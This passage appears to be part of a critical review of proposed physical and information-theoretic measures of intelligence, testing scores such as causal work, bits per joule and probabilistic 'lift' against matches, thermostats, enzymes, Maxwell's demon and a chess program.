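Fagan doesn't apply the undirected measure to a dropped match or a thermostat, but a rough calculation with invented figures can compare them. Suppose a burning match gives off 1,000 joules and starts a fire that releases a trillion joules from the trees in a day. Without the match, the forest would have dissipated almost nothing in that time. The other rows of the table also cover a day, except the chess program's, which covers one game.

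| System | Energy dissipated inside (J) | Extra energy dissipated outside (J) | Score (J per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | $10^3$ | $10^{12}$ | $4.1\times10^{-12}$ |
| Thermostat with a heater | 10 | $3.6\times10^8$ | $1.5\times10^{-13}$ |
| Thermostat wired to an air conditioner | 10 | $1.7\times10^8$ | $7.0\times10^{-14}$ |
| Chess program on a laptop | $10^5$ | 10 | $4.1\times10^{-25}$ |
| Firefighter who puts the fire out early | $10^7$ | $-10^{12}$ | $-4.1\times10^{-16}$ |

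The match scores highest, at nearly 30 times the thermostat's score. In a forest with ten times as much wood, an identical match would score ten times as high. The thermostat that makes a cold room colder scores about half as high as the one that works properly, and would outscore it if the air conditioner used more power than the heater. Outside the laptop, the chess program only causes a few pieces to move, so its score is tiny whether it wins or loses. The firefighter's score is negative because the forest dissipates less energy than it would have without them.

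The thermostat's score also depends on what "disconnected" means. The score in the table is for a heater that stays off without a signal. If the heater stays on instead, a working thermostat saves fuel, and its score is negative for the same reason as the firefighter's.

Fagan's definition requires only that $I_{\text{irr}}$ is above zero, and Fagan describes the definition as agnostic about how a system controls, infers or decides anything. So it doesn't rule out a match on the grounds that a match doesn't process information. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, points out that the numerator of Fagan's ratio measures a system's outward effect, not the quality of its internal model. The match is an extreme case because it has an enormous effect but no internal model.

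Fagan might accept some of these results, since he argues that intelligent systems "do not suppress physical dissipation; they organise and accelerate it". In his account, simple processes such as turbulence release energy when it is easy to release. Intelligence develops when constraints make brute force impossible, because a system then has to predict and plan to reach the energy. This may explain well why intelligence exists, but $\chi$ doesn't include the constraints, so a system that had to solve a hard problem to release a joule scores the same for that joule as the match.

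One of Fagan's simulations is a grid of cells that pass energy to neighbours with less of it. Fagan scores each patch by the ratio of the energy flowing out of it to an estimate of the information it loses, but says that this score alone isn't intelligence. To count as "intelligence-like", high-scoring patches must also persist over time and form coherent regions. Adding those conditions to the main definition would rule out a brief flash, but perhaps not a forest fire, whose front can hold together for days.

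The measure gives similar results for groups. Fagan says a group has emergent intelligence if its parts achieve a higher ratio together than they do with all exchange between them cut off. A match and the striking strip on its box would qualify, because they can burn down a forest only together.

### Letting the measure choose the boundary

Fagan evaluates intelligence relative to an admissible boundary and a level of description, both of which an observer must choose. Section 2.4 adds an optimisation rule that lets the boundary shift to wherever it makes the system most intelligent. One of Fagan's examples is endosymbiosis, in which one cell starts living inside another and they become a single organism. If the rule determined the boundary from the dynamics alone, the observer would have one less choice to make. A match might then also turn out to be only an arbitrary fragment of some larger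 system.

The rule seems to do the opposite, because a search for the highest ratio tends to pick out small triggers. Enclosing the forest along with the match moves the trillion joules from the top of the ratio to the bottom, so the score falls sharply. Enclosing only the head of the match, which gives off perhaps a tenth of the match's heat, makes the score about ten times as high as enclosing the whole match. Similarly, a boundary around the thermostat's switch scores far higher than one around the whole heating system.

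A test of admissibility could exclude the match if it required a system not only to store information but also to be able to return to its earlier state or do more than one thing. Requiring storage alone would not be enough. In Fagan's framework, a physical system stores information by having stable states with energy barriers between them, such as the two positions of a switch. A match meets that condition, because its unlit and burnt states are both stable and it needs friction to get from one to the other.

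Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem either. Fagan argues that if a system destroys its internal structure, it will have to rebuild it, which adds to $I_{\text{irr}}$ and lowers its long-run score. This assumes that the system needs the structure again, but a match doesn't. Even if we add 100,000 joules for making a replacement, the fire still dissipates about 10 million joules for each joule spent on the match.

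### What Fagan's simulations measured

The paper's numerical tests are all simulations, and none gives a score in joules per nat for a real device. Fagan uses a different stand-in for work in each simulation and says that the stand-ins need not agree numerically across systems.

In the first simulation, a network receives a varying signal, and its "work" is how well an observer can reconstruct past values of the signal from the network's present state. The score divides this work by a quantity proportional to the network's friction, and it rises steadily as Fagan reduces that friction. But when friction is weak, reducing it further hardly changes the network's memory, so the score was almost bound to rise.

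A second simulation compares two ways of recognising a signal's frequency. One uses a set of oscillators, and the oscillator closest to the signal's frequency synchronises with it. The other uses a digital counter that measures the time between the signal's zero crossings and erases its count after each one. Both are always right, but the oscillators are about a thousand times as efficient. The comparison supports the sensible point that a device whose natural motion resembles the problem may have less to erase. The comparison is less useful as a measurement, because the counter's energy use is a theoretical minimum while the oscillators' energy use comes from a model of their damping.

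In the third, a random network predicts the next value of a signal. Its work is the improvement over guessing that the signal will stay the same, and this is divided by how much the network's internal state changes at each step. The ratio is highest when feedback within the network is strong enough to preserve recent inputs but too weak to make the network chaotic.

In each of these tests, the observer chooses a task and a standard of success, which makes the tests closer to the earlier, goal-directed definition than to causal work.

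### Bits per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* separates learning from control and gives each its own score. To measure learning, it assumes that the environment has some hidden settings, $Z$, that determine what the learner observes. If $W$ is the learner's internal state, the information gained in an episode is

$$\Delta\mathcal{I} = I(W_{\text{after}};Z\mid W_{\text{before}}).$$

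Dividing this by the energy used gives the paper's "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule". Suppose a heater has eight equally likely power levels, so its level is 3 bits of hidden information. A controller that uses 6 joules to work out the level scores 0.5 bits per joule. The formula doesn't include a reward, but according to the paper, a high score doesn't guarantee success at any goal.

Landauer's bound limits how high the score can be. The learner knows about the settings only through its data, so it can't learn more about them than it learns about the data. Under standard assumptions about the physics of learning, what it learns about the data can't exceed the total entropy produced, in bits. If the learner's own entropy is the same at the end of each cycle as at the start, the two steps together give

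$$\Delta\mathcal{I} \le \frac{Q}{k_BT\ln 2},$$

where $Q$ is the heat released. At 300 K this is about $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits per joule, which the paper describes as far beyond current hardware.

The limit holds only if every step that dissipates energy is counted. A device supplied with blank memory can copy $n$ bits into it reversibly while releasing arbitrarily little heat, so its bits per joule can be made as high as one likes. But blanking the memory dissipated energy elsewhere, and the limit applies again once that step is included. The energy a machine draws can also differ from the energy it dissipates. A machine that draws 10 joules and stores 8 of them in a battery has dissipated only 2, so the paper recommends that experimenters report stored energy and exported work separately.

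For control, the second score divides empowerment, the influence a system can have on its own later sensor readings, by the expected energy use. The thermostat has up to 1 bit of empowerment. In the earlier example, this comes to 0.1 bits per joule over a day if we count only the device's energy, but about 3 billionths of a bit per joule if we include the heater's fuel.

The paper calls both scores benchmark-relative rather than universal. The benchmark's designer must specify the hidden settings, the boundary, the level of description and the time allowed, and comparisons are meaningful only when these stay the same. The paper also recommends leaving out of $Z$ any differences that never affect what the agent can observe, because a designer could otherwise inflate the scores with irrelevant detail. When nobody knows the hidden settings, it suggests using the shortest description of the data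 that a computer with limited resources can find. This description consists of a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained, and the model's length is a proxy for how much there was to learn.

These precautions still don't distinguish information that a system can use from information it merely contains. Suppose someone is equally likely to have wired a thermostat to a heater or to an air conditioner. During a cold week, the thermostat's switch is on half the time if it controls the heater and always on if it controls the air conditioner. The switch's position therefore carries 0.31 bits of information about the wiring. The thermostat gets credit for learning this information, although even complete information about the wiring wouldn't improve its behaviour.

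### Watts per intelligence

As Djordjevic describes it, Perrier's watts-per-intelligence relates an existing score for behaviour to energy use, with theoretical lower limits on the energy needed. This avoids defining intelligence in physical terms. If a human brain running on 20 watts and a computer running on 1,000 watts both scored 50 on some test, the brain would need 0.4 watts per point and the computer 20.

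Dividing a system's test score by the power it uses is a reasonable way to compare efficiency once people agree on a test. But although power is a physical observable, the score still depends on what the test's designer decided to reward. If the score is universal intelligence, for instance, a different reference machine could reverse the order of two systems without changing the power that either one uses.

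### Which structure is useful

Djordjevic thinks that all three approaches lack a way to tell useful internal structure from the rest. Crystals, flames and hurricanes create order too, and some systems of this kind even retain information about their surroundings. Djordjevic therefore counts only information that helps a system predict or control something that matters to its survival or goals:

$$C_u = I(M_t; Z^V_{t+\tau}\mid H_t).$$

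Here $M_t$ is the system's internal state and $H_t$ is the record of what it has recently sensed and done. $Z^V_{t+\tau}$ is the set of facts about the world that will matter after a chosen delay $\tau$. Conditioning on $H_t$ is meant to isolate what the system's learned model adds to its raw observations.

Learning efficiency is the gain in $C_u$ divided by the energy dissipated. A trained system that has stopped learning has a learning efficiency of zero, but Djordjevic doesn't conclude that it has no intelligence, because it keeps its useful structure. A third quantity, adaptive reach, is the system's average chance of surviving or succeeding across a chosen range of environments. Djordjevic reports the three separately instead of combining them into one score.

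A small worked example compares three agents that each see two random bits, one that determines the correct action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent stores only the relevant bit, the second stores both in a lookup table, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic calculates the energy each agent uses over eight rounds by assuming that the lookup table needs three erasures per round and the other agents need two, with each erasure using Landauer's minimum energy.

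| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Erasures | Useful bits per erasure | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The noise memoriser stores as much as the rule learner and uses as much energy, but learns nothing useful. Bits per joule alone may not distinguish them. The rule learner's 50 per cent advantage in efficiency over the lookup table is less informative, because it follows from the assumed number of erasures. The difference in reach comes from tests in 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits, where an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time.

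Taken literally, the formula implies that the bacterium has no useful structure, although the cell would starve without its chemical trace and its swimming rule. The trace depends only on recent sugar levels and random noise, so anyone who knows the history of those levels learns nothing more about the sugar from the trace. The swimming rule never varies, so it carries no mutual information.

The worked example avoids this result because it assumes an empty history. If the two observed bits counted as history, all three agents would score zero. An observer therefore has to decide which experiences belong to the current episode and which have already become part of the system. Djordjevic acknowledges that the example doesn't test the predictive part of the formula.

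Djordjevic proposes several tests of the theory. The most informative is whether $C_u$ is a better predictor than size or energy use of how well machine-learning systems adapt to new conditions. Another is to add irrelevant memories to a system and check that its stored information rises more than its useful information, and that its adaptive reach rises little. Stored information is almost guaranteed to rise more than useful information because $C_u$ excludes irrelevant information by definition, but adaptive reach could rise more than predicted.

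Djordjevic's filter excludes the match, which has no internal state that predicts anything about the forest. But to apply the filter, someone has to say which facts matter. Djordjevic writes that the standard of survival or success is a parameter of the framework and can't be derived from physics alone. A living thing's survival might supply that standard, but for an artificial system Djordjevic allows goals that someone else has chosen.

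## A measure of how far a system makes rare outcomes likely

Chattopadhyay's score uses only probabilities, not energy. By this definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it makes otherwise very rare futures likely, provided they are "valid". The rarity of a result measures how hard it is to get. Random noise also produces improbable results, but the validity requirement should keep those from counting towards the score.

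### Lift over a passive baseline

An observer starts with the passive baseline $P_0$, the probability of each trajectory when the system does nothing. The observer groups similar trajectories into cells and discards the cells that aren't valid. The observer then collects the remaining cells, least probable first, until their baseline probabilities add up to a small number $\delta$. If $V_\delta$ is this collection and $P$ gives the probabilities with the system at work, the system's lift is

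$$I = \frac{P(V_\delta) - \delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose that a room with its thermostat disconnected stays between 19 and 21 °C all day on one winter day in a thousand, and that the observer takes such days as $V_\delta$. A thermostat that keeps the room in this range all day on half of all days has a lift of $(0.5 - 0.001)/0.001 = 499$. The lift is 999 for a perfect thermostat, zero for a disconnected one, and −1 for a device that prevents such days altogether.

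Some lifts in the paper are too large to write out, so it also uses a double-logarithmic scale, $\Lambda = \log_{10}(\log_{10}(I+1)+1)$, on which a lift of 499 becomes 0.57. Since $I + 1 = P(V_\delta)/\delta$, $\log(I+1)$ is close to optimisation power, but it uses probabilities instead of counts of outcomes.

The choice of $\delta$ can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose system A reaches $V_{0.001}$ half the time but never reaches the rarest tenth of it, while system B reaches that rarest tenth one time in ten and never reaches the rest of $V_{0.001}$. With $\delta = 0.001$, A's lift is 499 and B's is 99. With $\delta = 0.0001$, A's is −1 and B's is 999.

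### Two theorems about an internal model

Chattopadhyay thinks that high lift comes from recursive self-simulation, in which a system models a world that includes itself and compares the futures its actions would lead to. The main theorem limits lift by how well the model identifies the rare valid futures. Let $\Phi$ be the share of $V_\delta$, by baseline probability, that the model marks as futures the system could aim for. The theorem assumes that the system makes the marked futures in $V_\delta$ at most $\alpha$ times as likely as under the baseline, and makes the unmarked ones no more likely.

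The proof takes two lines. Under the baseline, the marked part of $V_\delta$ has probability $\delta\Phi$ and the unmarked part has $\delta(1-\Phi)$. With the system at work,

$$P(V_\delta) \le \alpha\,\delta\Phi + \delta(1-\Phi) = \delta\,[1 + (\alpha-1)\Phi].$$

Subtracting $\delta$ and dividing by it gives $I \le (\alpha-1)\Phi$. With $\delta = 0.001$, $\alpha = 600$ and $\Phi = 0.5$, the system can raise the probability of $V_\delta$ to at most 0.3005, which is a lift of 299.5. For a lift of 499, the model would have to identify at least 83 per cent of the set.

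A second theorem addresses the converse. If some policy makes every marked future at least 600 times as likely, and the model marks 90 per cent of $V_\delta$, the lift is at least 539. The paper therefore calls self-simulation nearly sufficient for high lift. But the theorem assumes that such a policy exists, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

Neither proof requires the model to include the system itself, or even to be a model. The algebra holds for any division of $V_\delta$ into two parts. A high $\Phi$ also doesn't show that the model is discriminating, because a model that marks every possible future has $\Phi = 1$. The paper deals with false positives separately. If a system wrongly marks futures with a baseline probability of 0.009 and amplifies them equally, $\alpha$ can't exceed 100, since the total probability can't exceed 1. The system's lift is then at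 most 99, and the paper also applies an entropy penalty for correcting the mistakes.

Both theorems are about what the paper calls a system's intelligence potential, which depends on probabilities inside the system's own simulation. A gambler who wrongly believes in a method for winning the lottery every week has enormous intelligence potential in this sense. The paper uses a separate term, realised intelligence, for what a system achieves in the world.

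### Scores from passive matter to Maxwell's demon

The paper places eight kinds of system on the same scale.

| System | Lift | $\Lambda$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive matter | 0 | 0 | its behaviour is the baseline |
| Fixed-feedback controller | 1 to 99 | 0.11–0.48 | assumed amplification of 2 to 100 times |
| Repeated controller | 127 to 1,023 | 0.49–0.60 | seven to ten assumed doublings |
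| Demon sorting 100 molecules | 70 to $2.4\times10^9$ | 0.46–1.02 | distribution of molecular speeds |
| GPT-5 text | $6.25\times10^{13}$ | 1.170 | human score with a correction |
| Expert human text | $5\times10^{14}$ | 1.196 | estimated numbers of sentences |
| Demon lowering a gas's entropy by $10^{-19}$ J/K | about $10^{3146}$ | 3.50 | probability of a spontaneous decrease |
| Demon sorting 1 mm³ of air | $10^{4.5\times10^{14}}$ to $10^{2.3\times10^{15}}$ | 14.7–15.4 | distribution of molecular speeds |

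None of the controller scores comes from a real controller. Chattopadhyay assumes an amplification and converts it to the scale.

The human score starts from an estimate that there are $5\times10^{21}$ interpretable English sentences of roughly 3 to 20 words. The baseline makes them all equally likely. The target is a set of $10^7$ sentences of high quality, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each, so $\delta = 2\times10^{-15}$. Without having anyone judge any sentences, the paper assumes that an expert who sets out to write such a sentence always succeeds, which gives a lift of $5\times10^{14}$.

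Chattopadhyay estimated the entropy per character of 197 long prose samples from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and of 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The average was 0.74 bits for GPT-5 and 0.77 bits for the books. Over 100 characters the difference is 3 bits, so the paper divides the human figure by $2^3 = 8$.

This correction measures the variety of the text rather than its quality. The expert already hits the target every time, yet by the same formula someone typing letters and spaces at random, who produces 4.75 bits per character, would hit it $2^{398}$ times as often. The paper warns that entropy is only a proxy here and that it sets an unknown error term to zero. It argues elsewhere that making a model's output more random should raise its lift only up to a point, after which the text becomes incoherent. So we can learn very little about GPT-5 or human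 writers from this comparison.

The demon scores have a firmer basis in physics. The paper uses a fluctuation relation in which a gas is $e^{\Delta S/k_B}$ times as likely to gain an amount of entropy $\Delta S$ as to lose it. For $\Delta S = 10^{-19}$ J/K the exponent is about 7,243, so a demon that reliably produces the loss has a lift of about $10^{3146}$. This figure leaves out the resources needed for measurement, memory and erasure. It also grows with the amount of gas, even if the demon is no more intelligent. Applying the same rule to a cubic centimetre of air instead of a cubic millimetre makes the exponent a thousand times as large.

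### The thermostat under two baselines

The earlier example used a record of winter days as the thermostat's baseline. If the observer uses molecular fluctuations instead, as for the demon, the baseline is the chance that a room of about 50 cubic metres would warm itself from 0 to 20 °C by drawing heat out of equally cold surroundings. This would lower total entropy by roughly 110 J/K, so the probability is about one in $10^{3.5\times10^{24}}$. A thermostat with a working heater makes the warm room almost certain, so it scores about 24.5, which is far above human writers and above every demon in the table.

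Chattopadhyay acknowledges that a poor baseline can make lift too high or too low. But neither of these baselines is obviously wrong, and the thermostat is the same under both.

### What makes a future valid

In the paper, validity depends on the domain. In physics it means a trajectory is physically possible, and in biology it may mean an organism stays viable or keeps its functional organisation. For text it may mean grammar, coherence, factual consistency or relevance to the task. Chattopadhyay describes the choices of baseline, validity, level of description and resolution as conditions for a meaningful measurement, "not defects of the framework".

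That defence works for the level of description, which physicists also have to choose before calculating an entropy, but less well for validity. If a valid future is any physically possible one, the observer doesn't need a goal, but almost any disruption then scores highly. If a forest has a one-in-a-million chance of burning down on a given day, a dropped match that makes the fire nearly certain has a lift of about a million and a $\Lambda$ of 0.85, higher than that of any controller in the paper. The match also scored highly on causal work, for a similar reason.

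The paper lists relevance to a task and "functional success" as possible standards of validity. These stricter standards exclude the fire by bringing in a goal. In the text example, the baseline makes every interpretable sentence equally likely, so rarity can't help select the target. Chattopadhyay selects it by qualities such as literary force, originality and memorability. If an observer chose the $10^7$ dullest sentences instead, a writer who reliably produced those would get the same score as one who reliably produced Chattopadhyay's.

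A similar measure from another field has an explicit goal. The Panda's Thumb's *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) describes "active information", a quantity that Dembski, Ewert and Marks use in arguments for intelligent design in biology. They designate a set of genotypes as the "target", divide a search's probability of reaching it by that of a baseline search that favours no target, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio itself is lift plus one. Dembski (2026), in *Recent Work*, announces a long paper, still under peer review, that measures the degree of intelligence in successful search. According to its abstract, the theory covers human problem solving, language models and evolution without presupposing any particular view of intelligent causation. Even if it does, a search can succeed only if someone has specified what counts as success. $V_\delta$ also requires such a specification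 under any standard strict enough to exclude the forest fire.

Two observers who agree on $V_\delta$ and the baseline can determine the lift by counting outcomes, even if they disagree about whether those outcomes are desirable.

### A catalyst without a model

The paper concludes that "high lift cannot be obtained from randomness or actuation alone" and that high lift requires accurate self-simulation when amplification is bounded. Catalysts are a problem for this conclusion because they make rare reactions common without modelling anything.

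Phosphate monoesters, a class of compounds found in cells, break down in water so slowly that half of a sample would remain after $10^{12}$ years. Simple phosphatase enzymes carry out the same reaction about 30 times a second, according to *Metal Fluorides*, a review of the enzymes that act on phosphates. Without the enzyme, a given molecule has a probability of about $2\times10^{-20}$ of breaking down in the next second. Once bound to the enzyme, it is nearly certain to break down within a second. The enzyme therefore has a lift of about $5\times10^{19}$ and a $\Lambda$ of 1.32, compared with 1.196 for the expert writer. The outcome is physically possible, and it can also count as valid by the standard of viability because cells depend on reactions of this kind.

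The enzyme has no model, so it identifies no futures and $\Phi = 0$. The theorem's formula would then limit its lift to zero. But the theorem assumes that futures a system hasn't identified become no more likely, and the enzyme breaks this assumption, so it doesn't refute the theorem. The result that the paper credits to self-simulation, however, comes from this assumption. If a system can amplify only what its model has identified, it follows at once that a system with a poor model can't amplify much.

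The assumption can also fail for systems that do have a model. A chess program that looks six moves ahead may strengthen its position and so make wins far beyond its search more likely. Those wins are in $V_\delta$, but the program hasn't identified them.

The paper doesn't discuss catalysts, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it. One answer could be to count the enzyme as part of the passive baseline, which would reduce its lift to zero, but the same reasoning would put the expert's brain there too. A better answer comes from the paper's conclusion, which calls a system intelligent only if it models a world containing itself and also raises the probability of rare valid futures. That excludes the enzyme, but it also means that lift alone doesn't measure intelligence, because someone has to look inside the system for a model first. The paper doesn't check its fixed-feedback controllers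 for a model, and they get positive scores even though a simple thermostat simulates nothing.

An experiment like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's would scramble the correlations between a system's internal state and its surroundings. The chess program would then lose most of its lift, but the enzyme would not. Lift that disappears under scrambling would be better evidence that a system has a model than lift alone.

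### Scoring the chess program

Suppose the program wins nine games in ten against the earlier opponent, which random legal moves beat once in a million games. If the cells are the possible results and only a win is valid, the program's lift is 899,999 and its $\Lambda$ is 0.84. A version that plays to lose gets −1, but it would get a high score if the observer counted losses as valid.

To avoid choosing between winning and losing, an observer could count every legal game as valid and treat each game as its own cell. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a particular game of ten moves by each side has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ under random play, and one of a hundred moves by each side has a probability of about $10^{-295}$. Since $V_\delta$ includes the least probable games first, it would consist mostly of very long games. A program that checkmated its opponent quickly every time would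 then have a lift of −1, and one that shuffled its pieces for hundreds of moves could come close to the maximum.
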